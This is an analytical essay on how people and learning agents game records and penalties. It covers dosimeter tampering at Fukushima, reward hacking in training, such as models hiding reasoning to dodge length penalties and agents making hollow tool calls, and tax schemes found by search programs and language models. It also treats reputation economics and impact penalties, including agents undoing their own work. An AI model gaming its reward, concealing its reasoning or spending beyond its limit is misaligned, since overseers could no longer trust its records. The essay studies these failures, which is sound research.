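Hiding a radiation dose is more serious, because the worker's safety depends on the record. In December 2011 an executive of a subcontractor at the damaged Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant told workers to cover their dosimeters with lead. Japanese newspapers reported the following year that the executive had feared the workers would soon reach the annual limit of 50 mSv and have to stop working. Some workers complied and others refused. If a cover lets through two-thirds of the radiation, a worker whose record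 reaches 50 mSv has received 75 mSv.

A penalty on the total can't correct this, because the cover falsifies the total. An employer can compare each dosimeter with those of colleagues in the same room, or have workers wear a second one that only an inspector can read. Fines are a weaker safeguard if inspections are rare. If staying on the job is worth \$10,000 to a worker and inspectors catch one case in 20, the fine has to exceed \$200,000 for hiding the dose to leave the worker worse off on average.

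It may be better to let workers who reach the limit keep their pay and move to other duties, which would give them much less reason to cover a dosimeter. The employer then bears the cost of the lost work and may also want the readings to stay low, as the subcontractor at Fukushima did, so somebody else should keep the record.

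## Have learning systems been seen gaming such accounts?

Learning systems have gamed accounts in simulations and during training. In the clearest cases, researchers rewarded a system for lowering a recorded figure, and it lowered the figure without lowering what the figure was meant to measure. Other cases that researchers call "gaming" or "hacking" look more like optimization that the rules allowed, because the record was accurate and the system did what the rule rewarded. There is hardly any evidence about agents in ordinary use.

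### Shifting income between tax years

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues built the AI Economist, a simulated economy in which four workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. The workers learn by trial and error to get the most money after tax for the least labor. Each run lasts ten tax years. At the end of each year, the simulation taxes each worker's income for that year, shares the revenue equally among the workers and resets their income totals to zero. A separate learning program, the planner, sets the tax rates to promote both equality and productivity.

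High earners learned to lower their average tax rate by alternating between years of high and low income, under the planner's rates and under rates from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Both schedules tax some high income at lower rates than middle income, so concentrating income in some years reduces the total tax. In a 2021 version of the work, the planner's rates were highest on income between 39 and 160 coins and lowest just below and just above that range.

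Zheng and colleagues report in the 2021 version that the workers did not alternate under a third schedule, modeled on US federal income tax. That schedule's rates rise with income, from 10% to 37%, so alternating would have cost the workers money.

This comparison is good evidence that the workers were responding to the tax. Incomes might also swing for reasons unrelated to the tax, for example if a worker gathers materials one year and builds houses the next. But the federal schedule rewards steady incomes, which could have suppressed such swings. A flat tax would have made a cleaner comparison, because it rewards neither steady nor swinging incomes.

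Zheng and colleagues measured the saving by comparing the tax a worker owed with the tax it would have owed if it had earned its average income every year. They concluded that the planner's policy remained effective despite the avoidance. In the 2020 version, it scored 16% higher than the Saez formula on equality multiplied by productivity. However, workers avoided tax under the Saez formula too, so this result doesn't show how much avoidance lowered the planner's score. The planner's schedule also beat the federal schedule in nearly every setting of the 2021 version, which is a more useful comparison.

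No rule in the simulation forbids uneven incomes, and the record of each year's income is correct. If the government wants people with the same ten-year income to pay the same tax, alternating between high and low incomes defeats that purpose and counts as gaming. If its only goals are equality and productivity, as the planner's were, it may have no reason to object.

### Raising an asset's recorded cost

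The next case is easier to call gaming because the account itself ends up wrong. In *Detecting tax evasion*, Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016) describe STEALTH, a program from MIT and the research organization MITRE that searches for abusive tax schemes. They tested it on a known scheme involving American partnerships, which pay no income tax but pass their gains on to their owners. As with shares, the taxable gain is the sale price minus the basis, the recorded cost of the asset.

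In their example, a Mr. Jones owns 99% of two partnerships, JonesCo and FamilyTrust. JonesCo owns 99% of a third, NewCo, which owns a hotel worth \$200. Jones's share of the hotel's value is \$198 and his share of its basis is \$119, so a sale would give him a taxable gain of \$79. He avoids this in two steps:

1. FamilyTrust buys JonesCo's share of NewCo and pays with a promissory note for \$198. Under an option in the tax code for sales of partnership shares, FamilyTrust's share of the hotel's basis rises to \$198.
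2. NewCo sells the hotel to an outsider for \$200. Jones's taxable gain is now \$198 − \$198 = 0.

Jones controls both the buyer and the seller in the first step. FamilyTrust never intends to pay the note, because payments on it would be taxable. The basis is supposed to reflect what an owner paid, but here it reflects a payment that nobody plans to make.

STEALTH looks for such schemes by imitating evolution. It starts with 100 random sequences of transactions, keeps and recombines the ones that score best, and makes random changes. A second population, of 100 audit rules, evolves against them. Each audit rule spreads a total weight of 1 over several kinds of suspicious transaction. If a sequence produces a deductible loss d, and s is the total weight of the suspicious transactions in it, then

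score of the sequence = d × (1 − s)

The audit rule gets the same score with the opposite sign. A scheme therefore scores well if it saves a lot of tax through transactions that the current audit rules mostly ignore.

Hemberg and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 100 runs of 100 generations. In the first, the audit rules couldn't detect the hotel scheme. The search found the scheme in 34% of runs, and it then took over the population. In the second, the audit rules could detect it, and it never spread. In the third, every audit rule had to give one kind of transaction a weight of zero, as if the auditors had too few staff to check everything. The populations of schemes and audit rules then kept oscillating. A scheme that used the unchecked transaction spread quickly, the audit rules slowly shifted their weights to catch it, and then another scheme spread that the new weights missed.

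Hemberg and colleagues added the zero weight to produce lasting oscillations, because the first two experiments tended to settle down. The third experiment therefore shows what can happen when auditors always have a blind spot, but not that tax authorities and evaders must keep adapting to each other forever. The discovery of the scheme is also less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers knew the scheme in advance and gave the search the partnerships and assets it needed.

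Even so, the search clearly selected transactions for their effect on the account. In another test, the researchers added more partnerships between Jones and the hotel. The search found a version of the scheme in which FamilyTrust buys a share of the partnership that directly owns the hotel. In 100 runs, it never found the very similar sequence in which FamilyTrust buys a share one level higher, which leaves the hotel's basis unchanged and saves no tax.

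### Can language models find tax schemes?

STEALTH can use only tax rules that somebody has translated into code, whereas a language model can read the law itself. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, tested language models on 36 known American tax schemes. For each scheme, they also wrote a version with one step changed so that it could not work. They asked the models whether each original and altered scheme was "viable", meaning it had at least a reasonable legal basis.

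| Model | Working schemes judged viable | Broken schemes judged viable |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |

The models tended to say yes, so their high scores on the working schemes mean little by themselves. When asked the stricter question of whether a scheme was legally correct, they accepted 22 to 31 of the working schemes. The first three models in the table accepted none of the broken ones, but only because the researchers had rewritten the broken steps until those three models rejected them all.

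Inventing schemes was harder. Given only the relevant law, some background facts and the goal, OpenAI's o1-preview produced a scheme that a tax expert judged fully workable in 11 of 36 attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 7. When models had to fill in one missing step of a known scheme, the best model fully matched the original step only slightly more than half the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

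One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. A taxpayer joins an investment fund that makes two opposite bets, so that one gains what the other loses. The fund closes the losing bet while the taxpayer owns most of the fund. The other members then put in more money, which shrinks the taxpayer's share, and the fund closes the winning bet. The fund divides each gain or loss according to the members' shares at that moment. Suppose each bet moves by \$100 and the taxpayer's share falls from 90% to 30%. The taxpayer reports a loss of \$90 and a gain of \$30, for a net loss of \$60, although the fund broke even.

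In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (2025), Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles combined the two approaches. They wrote parts of several countries' tax law as formal rules and had a search program try different ways of setting up subsidiaries and licensing a patent between them. One of the most profitable results was the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which real companies used for about two decades. In this scheme, an Irish company managed from Bermuda licenses the patent to a Dutch company, which licenses it to companies elsewhere.

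In the model, each license can take 90% of the revenue of the company paying for it. A German subsidiary with revenue of \$300 million can therefore pay \$270 million to the Dutch company, leaving \$30 million in Germany. The Dutch company then passes \$243 million on to the Irish one. The search program did the planning, while language models only translated users' descriptions into formal rules. Fratrič and colleagues found even the larger models too unreliable at this translation, and they consider that the main obstacle to wider use.

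In both studies, researchers asked for tax schemes or for help finding them. The results are evidence of what language models can do when asked, but not evidence that a model would look for loopholes in a limit on its own behavior.

### Length penalties

Some reasoning models found such a loophole during training. These models normally write out long reasoning before they answer, which takes a lot of compute, so developers train them to skip it on easy questions. A common method gives a higher reward for a correct answer without a reasoning section than for one with it. Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* that a model trained this way, using an earlier method called AutoThink, had learned to close the reasoning section immediately and then reason at length in the answer. On competition mathematics problems, its "non-thinking" responses averaged 10,845 tokens,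 compared with 11,976 for responses with a reasoning section.

The rewards explain why. With a reasoning section, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Without one, a correct answer earns 2 and a wrong one −1. The training program checked only how the response began, so it recorded responses with reasoning in the answer as having none. Suppose that long reasoning gives the right answer 80% of the time. It earns 0.8 on average in the reasoning section and 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4 in the answer. The model gamed the account because the purpose was to save tokens and it saved few.

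A cap on the length of "non-thinking" responses would help, but a single cap for all questions works badly because a plain solution to a hard problem can be longer than full reasoning about an easy one. Gan and colleagues therefore set a cap for each question, at twice the average length of the final solutions the model writes when it does use a reasoning section. A response over the cap gets a reward of −2, even if it is correct. With this rule, the models used about half as many tokens as before training and became more accurate. Fewer than 10% of the responses recorded as "non-thinking" still contained hidden reasoning.

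Length penalties don't always lead to gaming. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports training three models with three kinds of length pressure: a fixed cutoff, a target length stated in the prompt, and a bonus for being shorter than other responses to the same question. All three count the whole response, so moving the reasoning to another part of it gains nothing. The reasoning did get shorter, often by more than half.

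The researchers worried that a model might save tokens by leaving out the real reason for its answer, which would make it harder to supervise. To test this, they gave the models misleading hints and had a second model judge from the reasoning whether a hint had changed the answer. When the hint was about the user's opinions, detection scores fell by at most 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter.

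When the hint was a false medical consensus, most scores fell by 0.1 or less, but the tightest length target, 512 tokens, lowered them by more than 0.2 in all three models. With that target, one model's reasoning appeared to ignore the hint in 40% of the responses that followed the hint, up from 6% before training. The models also became less consistent, often giving different answers to a repeated question. These are drawbacks of the penalty, but the models weren't gaming it, because it was meant to reduce token use and they did use fewer tokens.

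### Penalties for using tools

A penalty on tool use can also discourage useful calls. *S1-VL* (2026) describes a model that answers scientific questions about images and can call tools to help. An early version of its reward gave a full score for tool use if the model made no calls, and the model stopped using tools. Its developers changed the score to zero for no calls, full marks for one call and less for each further call, and added a bonus for using any tool. The model then started using tools again. The original rule allowed the model to earn full marks without tools, so the fault lay in the rule, and the model was not concealing any calls.

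The new rule may have its own weakness, because one call earns full credit even if it is useless. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes research agents that make tool calls in the required format but don't base their answers on the results. Their calls also tend to become repetitive. These agents are gaming a reward rather than a penalty, because their record of calls makes it look as if research informed the answer when it didn't. The paper proposes rewarding agents for using specific pieces of the evidence they retrieved.

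If extra calls cost nothing, an agent may make far too many. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a model to answer chemistry questions with tools and rewarded it for making the right calls, with no penalty for unnecessary ones. The model made 98% of the right calls but used 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed. In 97% of runs, it used up its call budget without giving an answer. The researchers then made the reward depend on precision, the share of its calls that were needed, as well as on recall, the share of needed calls that it made:

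reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the first model, this formula gives 2 × 0.197 × 0.9825 / 1.1795, or about 0.33. Models trained on such scores stayed within 0.1 of the required number of calls and always finished.

*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) sets a budget for each task and penalizes only the calls beyond it. The budget is one and a half times the number of calls in a reference solution, so a task that needs four calls allows six. The spare calls let the agent explore without a penalty. The budget counts calls instead of steps so that an agent isn't penalized for making three necessary calls at once.

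### Outside the laboratory

*My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a 2026 user post on OpenAI's forum, describes a coding agent that reached its subscription limit and continued on a separately billed service, at a cost of about $453 in one day. This is a single report. The user had told the agent to keep working until the job was done and had not forbidden paid services.

### Telling gaming from error

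In all the experiments where a system exploited a rule, researchers had trained the system or run a search against that rule. Optimizing against a flawed record is therefore known to produce gaming. It is much less clear whether an agent would game a limit it first meets after training.

The experiments also differ in how clearly they show that the rule caused the behavior. The chemistry study and STEALTH are the best controlled, because they changed only the reward or the audit rules. The AI Economist compared several tax schedules in the same simulated world. The S1-VL study changed two parts of the reward at once, so it is unclear which change restored tool use. Gan and colleagues found the hidden reasoning in a model that other researchers had trained with a somewhat different method, so their own cap may not explain the entire improvement.

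A test for gaming could use two versions of the same account, one with a gap and one without. Suppose an agent has a budget of 20 searches, and the counter misses searches run through a particular program in one version but includes them in the other. The researchers would randomly assign runs to the two versions, tell the agent which searches count, and keep their own complete record.

If the agent uses the program in 40% of runs under both versions, it probably has a habit or has misunderstood the task. If it does so in 40% of runs when the program's searches don't count and 5% when they do, it is responding to the gap. The complete record would show whether it also made more than 20 searches in total. If it stayed within 20, it gained nothing from the gap.

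Researchers could run this test on a finished agent, which would show whether it reacts to a rule it has just read. Or they could train a new agent under each version, which would show whether an agent finds the gap during training, even if it never mentions the gap and keeps using the program after the gap is closed.

Neither approach can show whether the agent was allowed to use the uncounted searches. As with batched API calls, that depends on what the budget is for. The designer has to write down the purpose before the test. Otherwise, almost any result could be called gaming afterwards.

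## How do reputation and rising penalties for repeat offences change behaviour?

A good reputation deters cheating when an agent would lose more by damaging it than it would gain by cheating. A reputation is a record of past behaviour, and the people who keep it can choose how to respond to it, whereas a tax office applies a fixed rule. Courts also respond to a record when they fine repeat offenders more. In each case the agent must weigh a gain now against worse treatment later.

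### When does a reputation deter cheating?

Suppose a seller can gain g once by shipping a faulty product. A clean record is worth a premium π in every later period, because buyers pay more or buy more often. If the seller loses the premium forever after cheating, and d is the discount factor (γ in earlier sections), the loss is

dπ + d²π + d³π + … = d/(1 − d) × π

The seller therefore stays honest if

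g ≤ d/(1 − d) × π

A premium of \$10 per period deters any one-time gain up to \$90 when d = 0.9 (a multiplier of 9), but only up to \$10 when d = 0.5 (a multiplier of 1).

The discount factor can represent the chance of remaining next period as well as impatience. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, model an online community where strangers meet at random and a fraction α of the members leaves each period, so 1 − α serves as d. Two members who cooperate get 1 each, and two who defect get 0. A member who defects against a cooperator gets 2, while the cooperator gets −1. Cheating gains 1 immediately but loses 1 in every later period if everyone refuses to cooperate from then on, so cooperation is stable as long as α is at most ½.

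Reputation deters cheating less when partners often don't see it. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) uses a model in which each player sees the other's reputation with probability q and otherwise assumes that it is good. A cheater loses only q × π per period on average. With d = 0.9 and q = 0.1, reputation deters cheating for gains of up to 0.9π, compared with 9π when partners always see it.

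A short record has a similar effect. If buyers forget after n periods, the loss is π × (d + d² + … + dⁿ), which is about 2.4π for d = 0.9 and n = 3. Harsher punishment can make up for the short record. Friedman and Resnick describe a rule under which a cheater must cooperate in the next period while the partner defects, after which everyone forgives the offense. The cheater gets −1 instead of 1 in that period, an expected loss of 2 × (1 − α). This loss at least equals the gain of 1 from cheating when α is at most ½, so a one-period record deters as well here as a permanent one.

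Reputation stops deterring cheating if everyone knows which period is last. If there are 10 periods, nobody has a reputation to protect in period 10, so everyone cheats then. Because they will cheat regardless of anyone's record, a clean record is worth nothing in period 9 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Friedman and Resnick avoid the problem by assuming that members don't know when they will leave. They also cite a model in which owners can sell their name when they leave, which gives them a reason to keep it clean until the end.

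### Cheap new identities

A cheater who can come back under a new name loses, at most, the disadvantage of being a newcomer again. If that disadvantage is K and the cheater suffers it next period, cheating is worthwhile whenever g is greater than d × K, however valuable the old reputation was. Friedman and Resnick describe a woman who joined an online chat room for people with eating disorders and made up her story. After the members found out and chased her away, she turned up in other support groups with new stories.

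Communities can raise K by treating newcomers badly. Among collectors who trade cards for the game *Magic*, the person without an established reputation has to send a card first and hope that the other will reciprocate. In Friedman and Resnick's model, veterans sometimes defect against newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. The authors call this "paying your dues". It keeps veterans honest, but it also penalizes newcomers who have done nothing wrong. The average payoff per period falls from 1 to

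1 − α/(2 − α)

which is about 0.95 if a tenth of the members leave each period.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large community whose members occasionally make mistakes. If members never made mistakes, they could trust every newcomer and agree to stop cooperating forever after anyone's first defection. In practice, one accidental defection would end all cooperation under that agreement.

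An entry fee makes the dues explicit, but it is hard to set when some members are much richer than others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, α is 0.1 and wealthy members care a hundredth as much about money as poor ones. A member can expect to earn about 10 in total, so a poor one won't pay a fee above 10. But the fee would have to be at least 111 to stop a wealthy member from cheating for a gain of 1 and then paying the fee again.

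Friedman and Resnick propose a pseudonym that each person can get only once per community. An intermediary checks who is applying and signs the pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic method similar to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Members can then trust newcomers who have such a pseudonym and refuse to cooperate with anyone who doesn't. This restores full cooperation without revealing anyone's real name, but people have to trust the intermediary not to issue a second pseudonym to the same person.

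### Why it pays to remember

A *principal*, such as an employer, who sees the results of an agent's work but not the work itself can also gain by making later payments depend on earlier results. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) proves that such payments can earn the principal more than any Markovian scheme, meaning one that depends only on the current state and the time.

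In their example, the agent can do a preparatory job and then a main job. The preparatory job costs the agent ¼ and brings the principal 1. The main job costs ½ if the agent does it carefully and brings the principal 2. The agent can also do it carelessly at a cost of ⅛, in which case it succeeds half the time. If the principal pays p for success, careful work is worthwhile for the agent when

p − ½ ≥ ½p − ⅛

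so p must be at least ¾. This leaves the agent a profit of ¼ on the main job.

A principal who ignores the agent's history has to pay ¼ for the preparatory job as well as ¾ for the main job, and keeps (1 − ¼) + (2 − ¾) = 2. A principal who uses the history can pay nothing for the preparatory job and offer the ¾ only to an agent that has done it. The agent's profit on the main job then covers the cost of the preparatory one, and the principal keeps 1 + (2 − ¾) = 2¼.

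This works only if the agent believes the threat. Once an agent has skipped the preparatory job, the principal would earn 1¼ by offering the contract for the main job anyway. An agent that expects this will skip the preparatory job. Bollini and colleagues therefore assume that the principal can commit to the payment rule in advance, and they note that Markovian payments can be enough in related models without such commitment.

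The principal doesn't need to remember the full history, only how much profit it has promised the agent from now on. Using this memory also makes the computation easier. Bollini and colleagues' algorithm finds a nearly optimal history-dependent scheme in polynomial time, while finding a nearly optimal Markovian one is NP-hard. However, the agent in these proofs plans perfectly from the start, although the paper's title refers to a learning agent. An agent that learns by trial and error would first have to skip the preparatory job often enough to notice what it loses.

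### Should repeat offenders pay more?

Most legal systems punish a second offense more severely than the first, but economists have found this hard to justify. Miceli (2012), in *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties*, explains that a fine equal to the harm an offense causes already deters everyone who would gain less than the fine, whatever their record. The standard theory therefore gives no reason to fine repeat offenders more.

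One argument for basing penalties on an agent's record is the same as the argument about reputation. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *On Offense History and the Theory of Deterrence*, point out that if a record raises later penalties, someone considering a first offense faces both today's penalty and a higher one for any future offense. However, Miceli notes that in their model a repeat offender pays the maximum fine both times. People who commit their first offense late pay the lower fine, so no individual's fine ever rises.

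Emons (2001), in *A Note on the Optimal Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, reaches the opposite conclusion to most legal systems. People in this model have two chances to offend, and the two fines together can't exceed their wealth. The government wants to deter every offense while catching as few offenders as possible, because detection is expensive. For an offense that brings in \$1,000 and a person with \$10,000, Emons's conditions give the following:

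| First fine | Second fine | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| \$2,500 | \$7,500 | 40% |
| \$5,000 | \$5,000 | 20% |
| \$10,000 | \$0 | 11% |

People pay the second fine only if they have already paid the first, so adding a dollar to the first fine deters more than adding it to the second. In Emons's model, the best scheme therefore takes all of an offender's wealth for the first offense and nothing for the second. Emons acknowledges that anyone the first fine fails to deter can then offend again without being fined. The scheme is still best if some people gain so much from offending that they should be allowed to do it twice, as long as everyone else should be deterred completely. In more complicated cases, the best fines may be different.

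Accidents can change the answer. Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses that May Have Been Committed*, considers a tax authority that can't tell whether a taxpayer left out some income deliberately or forgot it. If the case arises only once, the authority must either punish honest people or let everyone cheat. If it arises again and again, the authority can punish an offense only when the person's past rate of offenses is above

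a + √(2k × a(1 − a) × ln(ln t) / t)

where a is the rate of accidents, t is the number of periods so far and k is any number above 1. With accidents in 5% of periods and k close to 1, the threshold is about 8.8% after 100 periods and 5.5% after 10,000. An honest person will almost certainly face only a finite number of punishments, and nobody can gain in the long run by cheating.

The tolerance has to shrink. If it stayed at 2 percentage points forever, a taxpayer could cheat deliberately in 1% of periods and almost never be punished. With no tolerance, honest people would be punished repeatedly. Rubinstein also assumes that people care only about their long-run average. Someone who cares about the first 100 periods could add three deliberate offenses to the five expected accidents and still be under 8.8%.

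*Escalating penalties for repeat offenders* (Emons, 2007) adds accidental offences to the model with limited wealth. The best penalties still fall with repeat offences if the benefit of the crime is small, but they rise if it is large. Rising penalties work by making honesty more attractive, not by making a life of crime less attractive, presumably because an honest person rarely has two accidents and so seldom pays the higher fine.

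Rising penalties can also make sense if offenders differ. In Miceli's model, the authority doesn't know how much each person gains from an offense, punishment is costly to impose, and some people will offend whatever the penalty. A harsh first penalty is then partly wasted on people it can't deter. Suppose everyone else gains the same amount, and call the smallest penalty that deters them the effective penalty. Letting the first offense go and imposing the effective penalty for the second is the cheaper policy if

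(share who can be deterred) × (harm per offense) < (share who can't) × (cost of imposing the effective penalty)

If 20% of potential offenders can't be deterred, rising penalties are better only if imposing the penalty costs society more than four times the harm of an offense. Otherwise it is better to set a high penalty for the first offense and none for the second. In *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders*, Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1993) likewise found that the best fine for a second offense may be higher, lower or the same, depending on what offenders gain.

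The right penalty for repeat offenders also depends on how likely they are to be caught. Experienced offenders may get better at avoiding capture, which favours higher penalties, but the police may also watch them more closely, which favours lower ones. These models are all theoretical, so they can't settle which effect is larger. The strongest argument for rising penalties is that a second offence reveals something the first did not, such as intent or an unusually large gain. If it reveals nothing new, the models give little reason to punish it more heavily.

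### The ratchet effect

A record of good results can make an agent hold back. In Soviet planning, a factory that met or exceeded its target received a higher one for later years, so its manager had less reason to make an effort (Bhaskar, 2014). Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analyzes the manager's choice between a larger reward now and harder targets later.

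A simple version shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a manager earns a bonus b for each unit above the target, and each year the planner moves the target a fraction λ of the way toward the latest output. One extra unit this year raises next year's target by λ, the following year's by λ(1 − λ), and so on. After subtracting the bonuses lost in later years, the extra unit is worth

b × (1 − d) / (1 − d + λd)

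With λ = ½, this is 18% of the bonus when d = 0.9 and 67% when d = 0.5. A patient manager therefore has the most reason to hold back, although patience also makes a reputation effective against cheating.

The planner could avoid the problem by promising not to use good results against the manager, but that promise is hard to keep once the results are in. A firm generally knows more than the planner about what it can produce, so good results give the planner information that is tempting to use (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983, *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*).

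Evidence from people is mixed. In laboratory experiments, *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found a substantial ratchet effect that competition in the labor market nearly eliminated. *The Ratchet Effect*, which uses nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found that companies raise targets after good results. But managers who had done well tended to find their next target easier, so the study rejects the idea that the higher targets discouraged effort. This was especially clear where companies could make credible long-term commitments.

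### Reputation among learning agents

Researchers have tested reputation on learning agents mostly in games where one player can give up a small payoff to give another a larger one. Players rarely meet the same partner twice, so they rely on what others know about a partner. Helping those who have helped others is called *indirect reciprocity*. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes the simplest scoring rule, under which cooperation makes a player's reputation good and defection makes it bad. More complex rules also depend on the partner's reputation, so refusing to help a known defector doesn't necessarily harm a player's own.

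Reinforcement learners often fail to cooperate even when a reputation system would make cooperation stable. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that a reputation mechanism alone was not enough to sustain cooperation. According to *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024), adding some agents that don't learn and having the learners play against their own strategies did together sustain it.

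Learners may need this help because a good reputation brings a premium only if others already treat good and bad reputations differently. Agents that start out acting at random don't, so an agent that tries cooperating gives up some payoff and gets nothing back. It may then stop cooperating before the others have learned to reward it.

In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents learned both whether to cooperate and how to rate their neighbors. Defectors had higher payoffs at first, but cooperators overtook them as the ratings became more accurate. When the temptation to defect was raised, the agents had trouble identifying cooperators, and cooperation died out.

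Reputation can also raise cooperation without deterring anyone. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), it did so by changing how agents learned from one another, not by directly rewarding cooperative acts.

*SODE* (2026) found that language-model agents cooperate more with partners who have a high public score, even without any training in the game. Reasoning models distinguished more sharply between partners than instruction-tuned models did. In control games with no information about reputation, the reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and the instruction-tuned ones 20%, so some of the difference between the models is unrelated to reputation.

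*CoopEval* (2026) found reputation much less effective at getting language models to cooperate than repeated games with the same partner. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the last round, so defection was punished. But they cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history, which is the opposite of making newcomers earn cooperation. If those agents could change their names, even one that always cooperated would do better by taking a new name every round. Giving the models more information about a partner's past made cooperation slightly less common.

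A high cooperation rate doesn't show whether agents have learned to cooperate or to manage their record. Reinforcement learners rewarded only with the game's payoff benefit from a good record only through how others treat them. If a fixed rule updates reputations based on their actions, they have to act well to earn a good record, so cooperation and record management are hard to tell apart. There is a stronger hint of record management in language models, because *SODE* also found signs of "image concern" when it varied whether others could observe the agents' choices.

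Gossip is easier to manipulate, because messages can be false. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) reports that gossip can sustain cooperation among self-interested language-model agents if they read one another's messages before acting. That result doesn't show whether the agents would lie to protect a reputation. People do try to influence what others write about them. Friedman and Resnick mention an eBay buyer who, after a mix-up, received a check for more than the item's price and a request not to leave a negative comment. eBay's founder also had to urge users to give negative feedback when a trading partner deserved it, apparently because they feared getting it in return.

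## How should a penalty for side effects count earlier actions?

The penalties discussed so far depend on a record of something specific, such as a radiation dose or a number of requests. But designers often can't list everything an agent might damage. An *impact penalty* instead compares the present state of the world with a reference state, called the *baseline*, and grows with the difference. The baseline determines how long the effects of an earlier action count. If they count at every later step, the agent may undo its own good work to lower the penalty. If they count only once, the penalty gives the agent no reason to repair damage it has already caused.

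### Reward minus distance from a baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward for a step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the new state is from the baseline state s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty discourages side effects but, unlike a ban on all irreversible actions, allows them when the reward is large enough to outweigh it. A robot should go around a vase if walking through it would save only a second, but it should still break eggs to make an omelette.

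Researchers have mainly considered three baselines:

- **Starting state:** the state in which the agent began.
- **Never acted:** the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- **Last action:** the state the world would be in now if the agent had skipped only its most recent action.

The starting-state baseline requires the agent to store one state. The never-acted baseline also requires it to know how much time has passed and to predict what would have happened if it had never acted. Chance events make this prediction hard. Suppose a person walks into the room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should compare the present with what this person would have done on this occasion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) explains that it is unclear how to do that outside a simulator.

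The last-action baseline depends only on the state just before the action, so the same action in the same state always has the same penalty. This means the penalty isn't history-dependent, which makes it easy to use with standard learning algorithms but also causes most of the problems described below.

### The vase and the sushi

Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper describes a vase that will break if it reaches the end of a conveyor belt. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. To compare the baselines, suppose the agent rescues the vase with 18 steps left and loses 2 points at each step where the vase differs from the baseline.

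The never-acted baseline penalizes the agent for keeping the vase intact, because the vase would have broken without the agent. If the agent keeps the vase safe, the penalty is 2 × 18 = 36 and the agent ends with 14. If the agent puts the vase back on the belt and it breaks two steps later, the penalty is only 4 and the agent ends with 46. The best plan is therefore to rescue the vase, collect the reward and then let the vase break, which researchers call *offsetting*.

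With the starting-state baseline, the agent keeps the vase safe because the vase was intact at the start. With the last-action baseline, the agent loses 2 once, for the rescue. After that, the vase stays safe if the agent does nothing, so the agent gets no further penalty for leaving it alone and would get a second penalty for putting it back.

The starting-state baseline gives the right result here for a bad reason, because it penalizes any change from the starting state, even one the agent did not cause. Suppose the belt instead carries a plate of sushi that a hungry customer will eat at the end. The agent takes the sushi off the belt to keep it uneaten, as it was at the start. Preventing changes that the agent did not cause is called *interference*. In the other two baselines, the customer eats the sushi, so the agent has no reason to prevent it.

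### Which agents interfered and which offset

Krakovna and colleagues tested all three baselines with several measures of distance:

- **Unreachability** is higher the longer the agent would need to get back to the baseline state, and is at its maximum if it can't get back at all.
- **Relative reachability** averages over all possible states how much harder each is to reach from the present state than from the baseline.
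- **Attainable utility** measures how much the agent's ability to earn various other rewards has changed.

The last two can count either losses alone or all changes. With discounting, a state that takes longer to reach counts as partly lost. Without discounting, a state counts as lost only if the agent can no longer reach it.

| Distance measure | Starting state: took the sushi? | Never acted: put the vase back? | Last action: did either? |
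|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | no | yes | no |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | no | no | no |
| Relative reachability, discounted | yes | yes | no |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | yes | no | no |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, all changes | yes | yes | no |
| Attainable utility, losses only | yes | sometimes | no |
| Attainable utility, all changes | yes | yes | no |

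Unreachability is an exception because the moving belt makes the starting state unreachable whatever the agent does. Unreachability is therefore always at its maximum and gives the agent no reason to take the sushi. This is little reason to prefer the measure, because it also can't distinguish breaking one vase from breaking a hundred. In another test, agents with this measure pushed a box irretrievably into a corner, whichever baseline they used. The undiscounted measures that count only losses don't cause offsetting because they don't penalize the rescue, which the agent can reverse.

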